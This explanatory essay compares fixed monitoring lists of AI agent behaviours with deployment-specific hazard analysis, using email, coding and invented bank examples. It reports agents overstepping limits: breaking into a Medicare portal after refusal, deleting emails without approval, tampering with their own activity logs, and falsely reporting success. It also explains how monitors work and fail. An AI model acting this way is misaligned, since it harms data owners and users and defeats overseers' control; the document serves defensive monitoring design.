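# Tailoring the monitoring of AI agents to their goals, risks and deployment context

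## What it means to monitor an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that act on the world. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with software that lets the model search files, run programs, send messages or move money. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which act on a user's behalf.

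Monitoring an agent means reviewing what it does so that someone can step in when it does harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term more broadly, for any measurement of a system in operation. It sorts these measurements into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Mistakes, misuse and actions beyond the agent's authority fall mostly under functionality, security and compliance.

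The need for monitoring has grown as agents have shifted towards tools that take actions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all use over those months. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't prove that an agent called the tool, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. An agent without action tools can still mislead its user, but one with them can also delete a live database, and Stein notes that agents in real use have done so.

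### Tool calls and trajectories

A tool call is a single request by an agent to a program, such as to send an email or run a command. It names a tool and supplies arguments, which are the details of the request, such as which message to delete or which address to write to. After receiving an instruction, the agent works in a loop, making a tool call and using the result to choose the next one, until it finishes or something stops it. The trajectory is the full sequence of one run and consists of what the agent received, any reasoning it wrote down, and every call it made.

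An agent can report success when it has failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by reporting a successful booking. The actual outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A final answer that looks fine can also hide a failure earlier in the trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists incorrect reasoning, neglected tools and infinite loops among the failures that the trajectory can expose.

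### What a monitor can observe

A monitor is a rule, program, AI model or person that reviews an agent's behaviour and flags or stops part of it. The information it receives limits what it can catch.

Some of that information is input, meaning the user's instructions and the web pages, files and emails the agent reads. An outsider can plant instructions in those pages, files and emails, an attack called prompt injection. Tool calls are the most direct evidence of what the agent is doing. Written reasoning may reveal a plan before any call carries it out, but it is the agent's own account of itself. When the AI company Anthropic built a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, it gave the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's prose and the results of the calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that persuasive justifications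 in the agent's text could sway the monitor, and that a version with the extra text did worse on a test set of overstepping. But without the results, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Monitors can also use an agent's effects on other systems as evidence, such as changed files, sent messages and deleted database rows. These effects matter most when an agent writes and runs a small program, because the tool call may show only "run this script" while the deletions happen inside the script. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore records execution from outside the agent's process, which captures actions of helper scripts that the trajectory may omit.

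Whoever runs the underlying model can also read its internal activity. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes two detectors that read this activity just before each tool call. One estimates whether the agent needs a tool at that point, and the other estimates how risky its next call is. The estimate of need is useful because an ordinary check examines only the calls an agent makes, so it misses calls the agent should have made. Many companies that use agents cannot read the model's internal activity. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead uses the visible record, from which it computes 31 simple counts, rates and indicators, including repeated actions and execution errors. It also queries the agent several times at the same point to test whether its intentions stay consistent.

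### Flagging, blocking and timing

A monitor can flag an action for attention or block it, but blocking requires review before the action runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this mechanism. Let s be the current state of everything the rules concern, and t the tool call the agent proposes. The monitor holds the call back and works out the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ describes how calls change states. If the policy assigns "block" to s′, the call never runs, the state remains s, and the agent receives feedback so that it can try another way. Otherwise the call runs and s′ becomes the new state. The monitor must therefore predict each call's effects correctly, which is easy for "delete message 12" and hard for "run this script".

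Reviewing every action before it runs takes time, so designers limit this review to certain actions. Claude Code runs file reads and searches without review. It also runs edits inside the project folder without review, and a developer can inspect those later through version control. An AI model decides whether to allow shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run.

A monitor can follow an agent's trajectory during a run and interrupt the agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for this because agents act directly, so a failure can cause financial loss or the breakdown of a critical process. Monitoring during the run can also detect patterns that no single call shows. Chetan Arora of Monash University discussed an example with The Indian Express, in which an OpenAI agent compiling public data on medical spending was refused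 by an Australian Medicare website and then tried another route. Arora thinks a monitor should treat a retry after a refusal as a red flag. Claude Code has a crude version of this rule that stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after the agent has taken them, so it cannot prevent them. It does allow time to examine whole sessions, and it can lead to repairs and better rules. Its value depends on what happens after the monitor flags a transcript. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters in a company's review process can discard a flagged transcript before a person reads it.

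A person who answers an agent's permission prompts is also a monitor, though perhaps not a good one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which experimenters showed each of 1,053 paid testers one permission prompt whose text they had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of them. The gap may well be narrower in practice, because the testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic sells the product.

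### Who runs the monitor

The developer of the model or agent may run the monitor, as may the deployer that uses the agent or a platform such as the cloud service that hosts it. In Claude Code, they share the job. Anthropic writes the monitor's core instructions and supplies more than twenty default blocking rules. A company that uses the agent can specify which code repositories and internal services count as trusted and add rules and exceptions. Its administrators can also switch the monitor off. In August 2026, Anthropic made the monitor the default for several of its own plans but left it optional for the time being on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock.

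Each party has only some of the information needed to monitor an agent. The developer knows the model but not the deployer's procedures. The deployer knows those procedures but may have no record of the model's reasoning, and a platform may log every change without knowing what the user asked for. Arora adds that when agents of two companies deal with each other, neither company can follow the whole exchange.

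### Three deployments

An agent's deployment context is its task, users, data, tools and permissions, along with the sector it works in and the rules that apply there.

A personal email assistant can read, sort, send and delete its owner's mail. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) observes that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on the email's content, the goal and whether the account is for work or private use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described how her agent, OpenClaw, trashed or archived hundreds of her emails, although she had told it to suggest emails for deletion and take no action until she approved. She could not stop it from her phone. The same instruction to the same agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her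 emails*. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working record, and by her account her instruction was lost in the process.

A coding agent inside a company edits programs, runs tests and issues commands on shared machines. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

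As a third case, suppose a bank uses an agent to open customer accounts. The agent collects identity documents, sends them to an outside verification service, enters the results in the bank's records, and either opens the account or refers the applicant to a staff member. This example is invented, but Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* describes firms from banking to healthcare that deploy agents in critical functions without the monitoring infrastructure that regulators assume is in place.

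The risk of deleting a record depends on the agent and the record. For the email assistant, deleting an old advertisement may be the task itself. For the coding agent, deleting a branch it created an hour ago is routine, but deleting a colleague's branch may destroy work. For the bank's agent, deleting an applicant's file may remove evidence of an identity check that the law requires the bank to keep. A rule that only matches the word "delete" cannot distinguish these cases.

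### Misses and false alarms as sets

Which behaviours are unacceptable depends on an agent's goal and deployment context. A monitor misses unacceptable behaviours that it doesn't watch for, and raises false alarms when it watches for behaviours that are acceptable. A change in the goal or context can therefore change both the misses and the false alarms, even if the monitor still watches for the same behaviours.

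Take five behaviours, and a fixed list L that someone wrote for an email assistant whose goal is to clear out old promotions.

| Behaviour | On the list L? | Email assistant | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Deletes 200 records in one run | No | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| b. Sends an identity document to an outside company | Yes | Unacceptable | Acceptable (the verification service) |
| c. Uses a password that nobody gave it for the task | Yes | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
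| d. Marks an item as reviewed without opening it | No | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| e. Writes to someone without asking first | Yes | Unacceptable | Acceptable (requests a missing page) |

For the email assistant, U = {b, c, e}, which matches the list exactly, so there are no misses or false alarms. For the bank agent, U = {a, c, d}, so the same list correctly includes only c, the stolen password. It misses a and d and raises false alarms on b and e.

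Smaller changes have the same kind of effect. If the inbox's owner next asks the assistant to answer some invitations, writing to people is acceptable and mass deletion is not, so the list raises one false alarm and misses one problem. If the bank brings its identity checks in-house, sending documents out becomes a leak, and one of the list's false alarms becomes a correct warning. Similarly, Claude Code's monitor has to distinguish uploading code to the team's private repository, which is routine, from uploading the same code to a public one, which may be a leak.

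The main difficulty in practice is that few people write U down. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks whether the agent may use any platform or must respect unstated limits. Arora similarly says that monitoring "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". The sets also depend on how finely one describes behaviour. "Deletes a branch" belongs in U in some cases but not others, while "deletes a shared branch that the user did not name" is much easier to classify.

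We also need three rates, because sets do not show how often anything happens. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If we count each of the five behaviours once, the list has a recall of 3/3 and a false alarm rate of 0/2 for the email assistant, but a recall of 1/3 and a false alarm rate of 2/2 at the bank. The base rate is the share of all runs in which the harmful behaviour occurs. When it is very low, even a small false alarm rate can leave most flags false.

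Anthropic published such rates for Claude Code's monitor. The monitor let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Both figures come from one company's use of a coding agent, so a bank, for example, would have to measure its own.

NIST's open questions include whether monitoring should be tailored to the use case, and people who work on agents decide what to monitor for in at least four ways. Some favour one list for all agents, because certain behaviours, such as using a stolen password, are unacceptable almost everywhere. Others would derive the measures for each deployment from an analysis of the losses to be avoided and the conditions that lead to them, as Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) do for computer-controlled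 physical systems in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a new policy for each task that permits only what the task requires. A fourth view is that nobody needs to specify what to monitor for in advance, because a capable AI monitor can read the full context and judge each action as it happens.

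## The case for one common list of behaviours to watch

A fixed list is a set of monitored behaviours written in advance and applied unchanged to every deployment. The email assistant's list did badly at the bank, but a defender of fixed lists could blame the choice of entries. A list for both agents should include using a stolen password but not sending documents to an outside company. It is also wrong for any agent to rewrite the log of its own actions. If there are enough such behaviours, every operator can watch for them without first studying its own business.

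### What operators gain from sharing a list

Small deployers gain the most from a common list. Suppose a dental practice buys an agent to book appointments. Nobody there can analyse how the agent might fail, and the practice won't hire anyone to do it. A ready-made list would give it some protection from the first day. Larger organisations find this analysis hard too. Rao and colleagues' NIST report drew on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market.

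A shared list also lets outsiders compare operators. If two companies each report five flags per 10,000 runs, but one watches for stolen passwords and the other for mass deletions, comparing their figures is of little use. Public records of AI incidents already have this problem. Agarwal and Nene, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that each incident database applies its own criteria. One workshop participant complained that teams calculated their metrics differently for each use, which prevented the organisation from building monitoring into a common platform.

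The argument is stronger for rare harms. Suppose an agent misuses a password once in 100,000 runs, and a small firm runs its agent 10,000 times a year. The firm has about a 10% chance of seeing even one case in a year, so it has almost no real cases on which to measure its monitor's recall. A hundred such firms would together see about ten cases a year, but they can pool those cases only if they all define the behaviour the same way.

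Pooling also lets one firm's incident improve everyone's monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic afterwards searched hundreds of millions of its own conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to testimony in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Firms have no settled way to share such lessons. OpenAI conceded, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it shares incidents in which its models act against its intentions.

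Governments may soon make a common list necessary. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government website. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But Infobae points out that the announcement did not define what counts as a model acting out of control. Companies cannot report such events consistently without a definition, and a common list would supply one.

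### The precedent in computer security

Computer security experts have decades of experience deciding what to watch for. Their intrusion detection systems, which spot break-ins, work in three main ways, and each requires a different amount of knowledge about the protected network.

Signature-based detection compares activity with a collection of known bad patterns, such as a string of bytes from a known virus, and flags any match. Nobody has to describe the protected network, so one company can write a signature and millions of computers can use it the same day. But the system misses any attack whose pattern nobody has recorded yet.

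Anomaly detection uses a record of a deployment's normal activity to estimate how probable each new event is, and flags events whose probability falls below a threshold. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless but unusual events, such as an accountant working at midnight before a tax deadline. It needs a history from each deployment, and a new one when the work changes. If an intruder was already active while the system gathered that history, it will treat the intrusion as normal.

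Specification-based detection uses written rules about what a program or user may do in a given deployment, and flags everything else. For example, a rule might allow a print server only to read the print queue and write to the printer. This method can detect new attacks as readily as old ones, and it doesn't flag an accountant for working at midnight if the rules allow it. But someone must understand the program well enough to write the rules, and must revise them whenever the program's job changes.

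A common list of agent behaviours is a collection of signatures, and S is the only term without a subscript D. Virus signatures work on almost any computer because a copy of a known virus has almost no legitimate use. Agents mostly do harm with ordinary tools, so a signature for a harmful deletion will also match routine deletions. Even in computer security, some signatures need local adjustment. For example, software for breaking into networks suggests an attack at most companies but is standard equipment at a firm that tests its clients' defences.

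### What official lists contain

Official documents on monitoring agree on broad headings and leave most of the detail to the deployer. Rao and colleagues propose six categories and pose a question for each: whether the system continues to work as intended (functionality), is safe from attack and misuse (security), follows the relevant rules (compliance), provides steady service (operations), offers quality and transparency to the people involved (human factors), and promotes human flourishing (large-scale impacts).

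Rao and colleagues derived these categories by sorting workshop comments and excerpts from 87 papers. The categories describe what people monitor or want to monitor, and nobody has to adopt them. They specify no signals or thresholds, and "as intended" is undefined until the deployer writes down what it intended. The practitioners asked for shared standards but also reported that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, which is hard to reconcile with that request. Their comments are good evidence of demand for a common list, but not evidence that one would work.

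The Australian Government goes further in a standard for its own agencies that use AI agents. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. The standard lists thirteen kinds of monitoring that this "may include", so an agency can meet the criterion without adopting any particular one. Under AGT.8.2, agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central layer where staff can see which agents are running and their risks, costs and compliance.

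Most of the thirteen items cannot work until the agency supplies something of its own, as these six show.

| Item on the Australian list | What the agency still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Acting only within the permitted scope | The rules and permissions of each agent |
| Goal drift | The agent's goals, and how far it may depart from them |
| Unexpected patterns of behaviour | A record of expected behaviour |
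| High processor use or slow responses | The level that sets off an alert |
| Error messages from failed tool calls | Which errors matter, and what the agent should do next |
| Injection attacks on tools | Little for known attacks, which look much the same across agencies |

Checking whether an agent stays within its scope is specification-based detection, and checking for unexpected patterns is anomaly detection. Only the last row comes close to a signature that agencies could share. The standard's example of a scope limit is an agent that may not delete emails, audit logs or datasets. This restriction is sensible for many agents, but it would stop an email assistant from deleting old promotional emails.

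*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which came out of an international meeting in May 2026. One of them, runtime assurance, concerns agents that change after approval. For example, an agent that keeps notes between sessions may gradually stop behaving like the agent that passed the tests. The principle requires the agent's stored information and actions to keep satisfying the properties validated before release, even as its inputs and surroundings change.

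The Singapore document divides this work between several parties. Developers protect the agent's memory from planted information and make it possible to restore an earlier state. Cloud platforms keep sessions separate, and deployers set intervention thresholds to suit their own operations. The principle calls for comparing the running agent with the approved one, but it doesn't specify which properties to validate. So if a bank never tested whether its agent opens documents before marking them as reviewed, an agent that doesn't open them can still pass.

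The Singapore document also requires monitoring to run independently of the agent, without relying on the agent's own reports. This may be the most widely applicable requirement in the three documents, because a monitor that relies on records the agent can edit is weak whether the agent manages an inbox or works in a bank. According to The Indian Express, the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

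### An agent that is refused and tries another route

A common list needs specific behaviours as well as reliable records. One candidate is trying another way in after being refused access, a pattern that preceded the break-in that prompted the Australian review.

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese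 as saying that the portal had clearly told the agent "no" and that the agent "found a way around those blocks".

The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. The delay was more serious. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident in August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had also failed to detect the break-in, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

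A monitor with Arora's rule about retries after a refusal might have interrupted the run at the portal, or at least drawn attention to it within hours. The rule also suits a common list because applying it requires no knowledge of medical statistics.

A monitor needs to see the agent's whole trajectory. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contacts with three other sites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal". Documents released in November showed that the agent had sought non-public data from the Institute before it moved on to Medicare. The Institute could see a failed request and the Medicare portal's operators could see an intrusion, but only OpenAI held the record that connected them.

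The Medicare case is evidence for the rule's recall, but it is only one example. It doesn't show the false alarm rate, because nobody has published how many of those billions of runs contained a refusal followed by a harmless second attempt. Probably a great many did. When a newspaper archive requires a subscription, for example, looking for the same figure on a public website is good research. Even in the Medicare case, the agent's move from the Institute to another agency's statistics could have been innocent if it had accepted the portal's refusals.

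OpenAI's remedy has a similar limit. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they interact with the internet in an unforeseen way. He said this allowed the company to warn the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access, Infobae reports. Other developers could use the same alarm in their own tests, because they decide beforehand which internet access a test requires. It would not suit an agent that does market research, because most of that work involves visiting websites that nobody foresaw.

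### The same signal in a coding agent

Coding agents often run into errors and refusals, and much of their work is trying again. The Australian standard suggests that agencies build in fallbacks for failed tool calls, so an agency that follows it will design its agents to try something else when a call fails.

Some second attempts are still alarming. In each row below, the agent meets an obstacle and tries another way.

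| What the coding agent meets | Ordinary next step | Worrying next step |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails | Corrects the program and runs the test again | Deletes the test |
| The computer refuses to run a script the agent has just written | Marks its own script as runnable | Runs it with administrator rights that nobody granted |
| The server rejects a direct change to the team's main branch | Submits the change for a colleague to review | Switches off the branch's protection |
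| A login has expired | Asks the user to sign in again | Uses another person's login that it found on the machine |

Suppose a rule flags every session in which an agent tries again after an error or refusal. If this happens in 300 of every 1,000 coding sessions, and one of those 300 contains a real attempt to get around a restriction, the rule raises 299 false flags. An agent that only looks up entries in one internal database might meet a refusal twice a month, so a person could easily review every flag. The rule may have the same recall in both deployments, but its users will probably learn to ignore it in the coding deployment.

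The monitor can avoid many of these false alarms by separating refusals from faults. Web servers already label their replies with standard codes, such as 403 when the server refuses a request and 503 when the service is temporarily unavailable and the agent can reasonably try again later. The codes are not fully reliable, since some servers answer "not found" to hide that a private page exists. Claude Code's limit on blocked actions avoids this ambiguity by counting only blocks issued by its own monitor. However, that count leaves out refusals by outside websites, which were the ones that mattered in the Medicare case.

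Separating refusals from faults isn't enough to settle the third row of the table. The server has refused the agent, and the agent takes another route by submitting the change for review, but the company wants it to take that route. To distinguish this from switching off the protection, the monitor needs information about which routes the system's owner offers, and these differ between deployments.

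### A common core with local additions

A defender of the common list can accept all this and propose a smaller one. Every operator would watch for a core set of behaviours, C. The operator of deployment D could remove a few exceptions, X_D, where its work requires them, and would add new entries, N_D, for its own risks. What it watches for is then

W_D = (C \ X_D) ∪ N_D,

which means the core without the exceptions, together with the additions.

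Of the five behaviours considered for the email assistant and the bank agent, only using a password that nobody gave the agent was unacceptable for both. A core list containing only that behaviour catches one of the three unacceptable behaviours for each agent, a recall of 1/3, and raises no false alarms. If the inbox's owner and the bank each add the two other behaviours that are unacceptable in their own setting, recall rises to 3/3 for both agents, still without false alarms. Real deployments won't divide so neatly, but the example shows that a core list that is safe to apply everywhere may catch only a small share of what can go wrong in any one place.

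The entry on refused agents could go into the core if its wording lets each operator fill in local details. It might read, "After an access control refuses the agent, the agent reaches the same system or data by a route that the owner does not offer." All operators would count these events under the same name, but each would specify which messages count as refusals and which routes the owner offers, such as review by a colleague for the coding agent or referral to a staff member for the bank's agent.

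Arora's list of behaviours that current monitors tend to miss gives some idea of how large the core could be. It includes agents editing their own logs, slow and persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, and the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. Log editing could go into the core almost unchanged, but detecting unintended tool use requires a statement of what the tool is meant for. Coordination is suspicious among agents that should work alone, but many companies deliberately run agents in teams.

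Both the exceptions and the additions to the core would need careful control. Two operators with different exceptions no longer count the same events, so comparing their counts is much less useful. They could publish their core counts before applying any exceptions, though a firm that tests other companies' security would then look worse than it is. Adding behaviours in response to incidents could also skew the core. One participant in the NIST workshops objected that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage, and a core that grew the same way would fill up with behaviours from recent, publicised incidents at large companies.

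Small deployers remain the hardest part of the case. The common list appealed to them because they could not do their own analysis, but local additions require that analysis. A vendor or trade association could write one set of additions for all dental practices, although experiments would need to test whether the set stays accurate from one practice to the next. Outside assessors would also find it easier to check that an operator monitors the behaviours on the common list than to judge whether it has chosen the right additions.

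For the dental practice, the core plus a borrowed set of additions may well be the best protection it can manage. A bank has more to lose and more staff to spare, but it still has to work out that its additions should include mass deletions and unopened documents, because it cannot infer this from the core.

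## The case for deriving measures from a hazard analysis of each deployment

To choose additional measures, the bank's staff can list the outcomes they need to avoid, work out how the agent could cause each one, and watch for the events that come before it. Engineers call this a hazard analysis, and they routinely do one for aircraft and medical devices.

Each deployment should have its own hazard analysis because a sensible rule can fail in surroundings its author never considered. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in coastal Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a road, this usually means that someone is towing the car away. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. The device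 worked as designed, and testing it on roads would not have exposed the problem.

Leveson and Thomas teach a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's view that many accidents happen without any part breaking. The analyst works backwards from losses to the actions that could cause them. The bank's agent can serve as an example, though the bank, its rules and its numbers are invented, and a real analysis would be much longer.

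### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. To find the losses, the analyst lists the stakeholders, asks what each one values, and records the opposite of each value as a loss. The bank values its money and its good standing with the regulator, while applicants value their privacy and a prompt decision.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. An account that the bank opened without confirming the holder's identity does no harm if the holder is honest, but it can lead to a loss if the holder is a criminal. The bank concentrates on preventing unchecked accounts because it can control that, but not whether criminals apply. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard.

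| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals move money through a new account | H1. An account is open although the bank has not confirmed the holder's identity | C1. Every open account belongs to someone whose identity the bank has confirmed |
| Outsiders obtain applicants' private information | H2. Someone with no right to an identity document has a copy | C2. Only parties with a right to an identity document have a copy |
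| The regulator fines the bank because it cannot prove its checks | H3. The record of an identity check is missing or false | C3. The bank holds a true record of every identity check |
| Eligible people go without an account | H4. A complete application has no decision after three working days | C4. Every complete application receives a decision within three working days |

A constraint can also specify what must happen once a hazard has arisen. For example, if an account is open without a confirmed identity, the bank must find and freeze it before money leaves. This kind of constraint requires monitoring, because the bank cannot freeze an account it doesn't know about. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than seven to ten broad hazards and dividing them later, since omissions are hard to notice in a long list.

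### Unsafe actions and their causes

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. At the bank, compliance staff set the agent's rules and decide the cases it refers to them. The agent gives commands to the records system and sends documents to the verification service, which returns a result. The diagram alone can expose a flaw. Here, the staff are told about the applicants the agent refers but not about the accounts it opens by itself, so they wouldn't notice if it stopped referring doubtful cases.

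The analyst then takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | After a complete check, the agent neither opens the account nor refers the applicant (H4) |
| The controller takes it when it should not | The agent marks a passport as reviewed without opening the file (H3) |
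| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent opens an account before the verification service has replied (H1) |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The agent gives the verification service access to an applicant's folder and leaves the access in place after the check (H2) |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe. Opening accounts, for example, is the agent's job, and it creates a hazard only in certain situations, such as before the reply arrives or after a failed check.

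The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen or how a correct action could fail to take effect. Often the controller's model of what it controls is wrong. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose computer received a touchdown signal in mid-air because the landing legs had vibrated as they unfolded. The computer registered a landing and switched off the thrusters. This happened to the Mars Polar Lander when it was still 40 metres above the ground.

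The bank's agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the verification service is overloaded and returns an empty reply. The agent expects a list of problems, so it takes the empty reply to mean there are none and opens the account. Someone might also plant text in an uploaded document to make the agent believe that staff have already checked the applicant. A correct action can also go wrong later, for example if the agent refers an applicant to staff but their queue rejects the message and nobody sees it.

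Scenarios help the bank decide where to get its evidence. A monitor that read only the agent's summary of the check would miss the empty reply, so it needs to read what the verification service sent.

### From a constraint to a monitoring measure

A constraint describes what must be true, but monitoring it also requires a signal to observe, a threshold, and a response when the signal crosses the threshold. For each warning sign, Leveson and Thomas recommend recording the assumption that the system's safety depends on, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it proves false.

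They want the response settled in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. Leveson gives the example of a chemical company whose engineers classified a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. The designers of a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident.

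It can be difficult to word a constraint so that a program can check it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Doshi and colleagues derive from the user's interest in privacy the requirement that notification emails must not include private information unless the user allows it. A program cannot check this directly, because it would have to know which details are private.

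They therefore replace the requirement with a stricter rule that no email may contain details of an event its recipient isn't attending. If every piece of data carries a label, a program can check this before each email is sent. The rule prevents the leak even if no monitor would have recognised the appointment's title as sensitive. However, it also stops the agent from telling a colleague that the user is at the airport without the user's confirmation.

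Doshi and colleagues allow four kinds of response: the system can block an action, require one (such as an email to every attendee after each change), allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. They tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using a program that searches every sequence of events up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but the team had not yet tried them on a working agent, where a wrong label could still let private details through.

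Some constraints need little monitoring because the system itself can enforce them. Leveson and Thomas prefer designing a hazard out to watching for it. The bank, for example, could change its records system so that no account opens without a reference number from the verification service. The monitor would then mainly have to confirm that this requirement is still enforced.

For most of the bank's constraints, a single violation requires a response. For the flow of referrals, however, the bank has to decide how unusual a day's count must be before it responds. Suppose staff used to refer 8% of applicants and the agent handles 500 applications a day. The bank then expects 500 × 0.08 = 40 referrals a day. If applications are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 6. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are 22 and 58, and the daily count would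 fall outside them by chance about once a year. Real applications come in clusters, such as when students arrive in September, so the bank should expect more false alarms than that.

The whole derivation gives five measures.

| Constraint | Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Confirmed identity | The verification service's own reply, which the monitor matches to the applicant before an account opens | One attempt to open an account without a matching pass | Block the attempt and refer the applicant to staff |
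| C2. No leaked documents | The address to which each identity document goes | One address other than the verification service's | Hold the document and alert the privacy officer |
| C3. True records | The document store's log of opened files, set against the files marked as reviewed | One mark on an unopened file | Cancel the mark and have a person review the file |
| C3. Complete records | Commands to delete an applicant's file | One command | Block the command until a staff member approves it |
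| C1 and C4. Doubtful cases reach staff | The number of referrals that arrive in the staff's queue | Fewer than 22 or more than 58 in a day of 500 applications | Test the queue and recheck 20 of that day's new accounts |

Every measure traces back to a loss, so anyone who wonders why the bank watches the document store's log can follow the chain to the regulator's fine. The chain also helps when the deployment changes. If the bank brings its identity checks in-house, C2 still holds, but the verification service is no longer entitled to the documents, so the bank must remove the service's address from the second measure.

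STPA can also lead to measures that aren't about the agent. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. One unsafe action it describes is the company's safety team shutting the agent down only after it has done harm. This could happen because the team spotted the problem but waited for approval, or because the warning sat in a queue.

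The published safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues reviewed include a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls. The company should therefore measure the time from a flag to a shutdown, which a list of agent behaviours would not include. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public documents, so they identified hazards worth checking for but did not observe any.

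### Hazards that nobody imagined

On the five behaviours considered for the email assistant and the bank, the derived measures do better than the email assistant's list. They catch the mass deletion and the unopened document, and they raise no alarm when the agent sends documents to the verification service or asks an applicant for a missing page. Their recall is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the list, which also raises two false alarms. The comparison is generous to the derived measures, because the bank is invented and its hazard analysis could be made to fit it.

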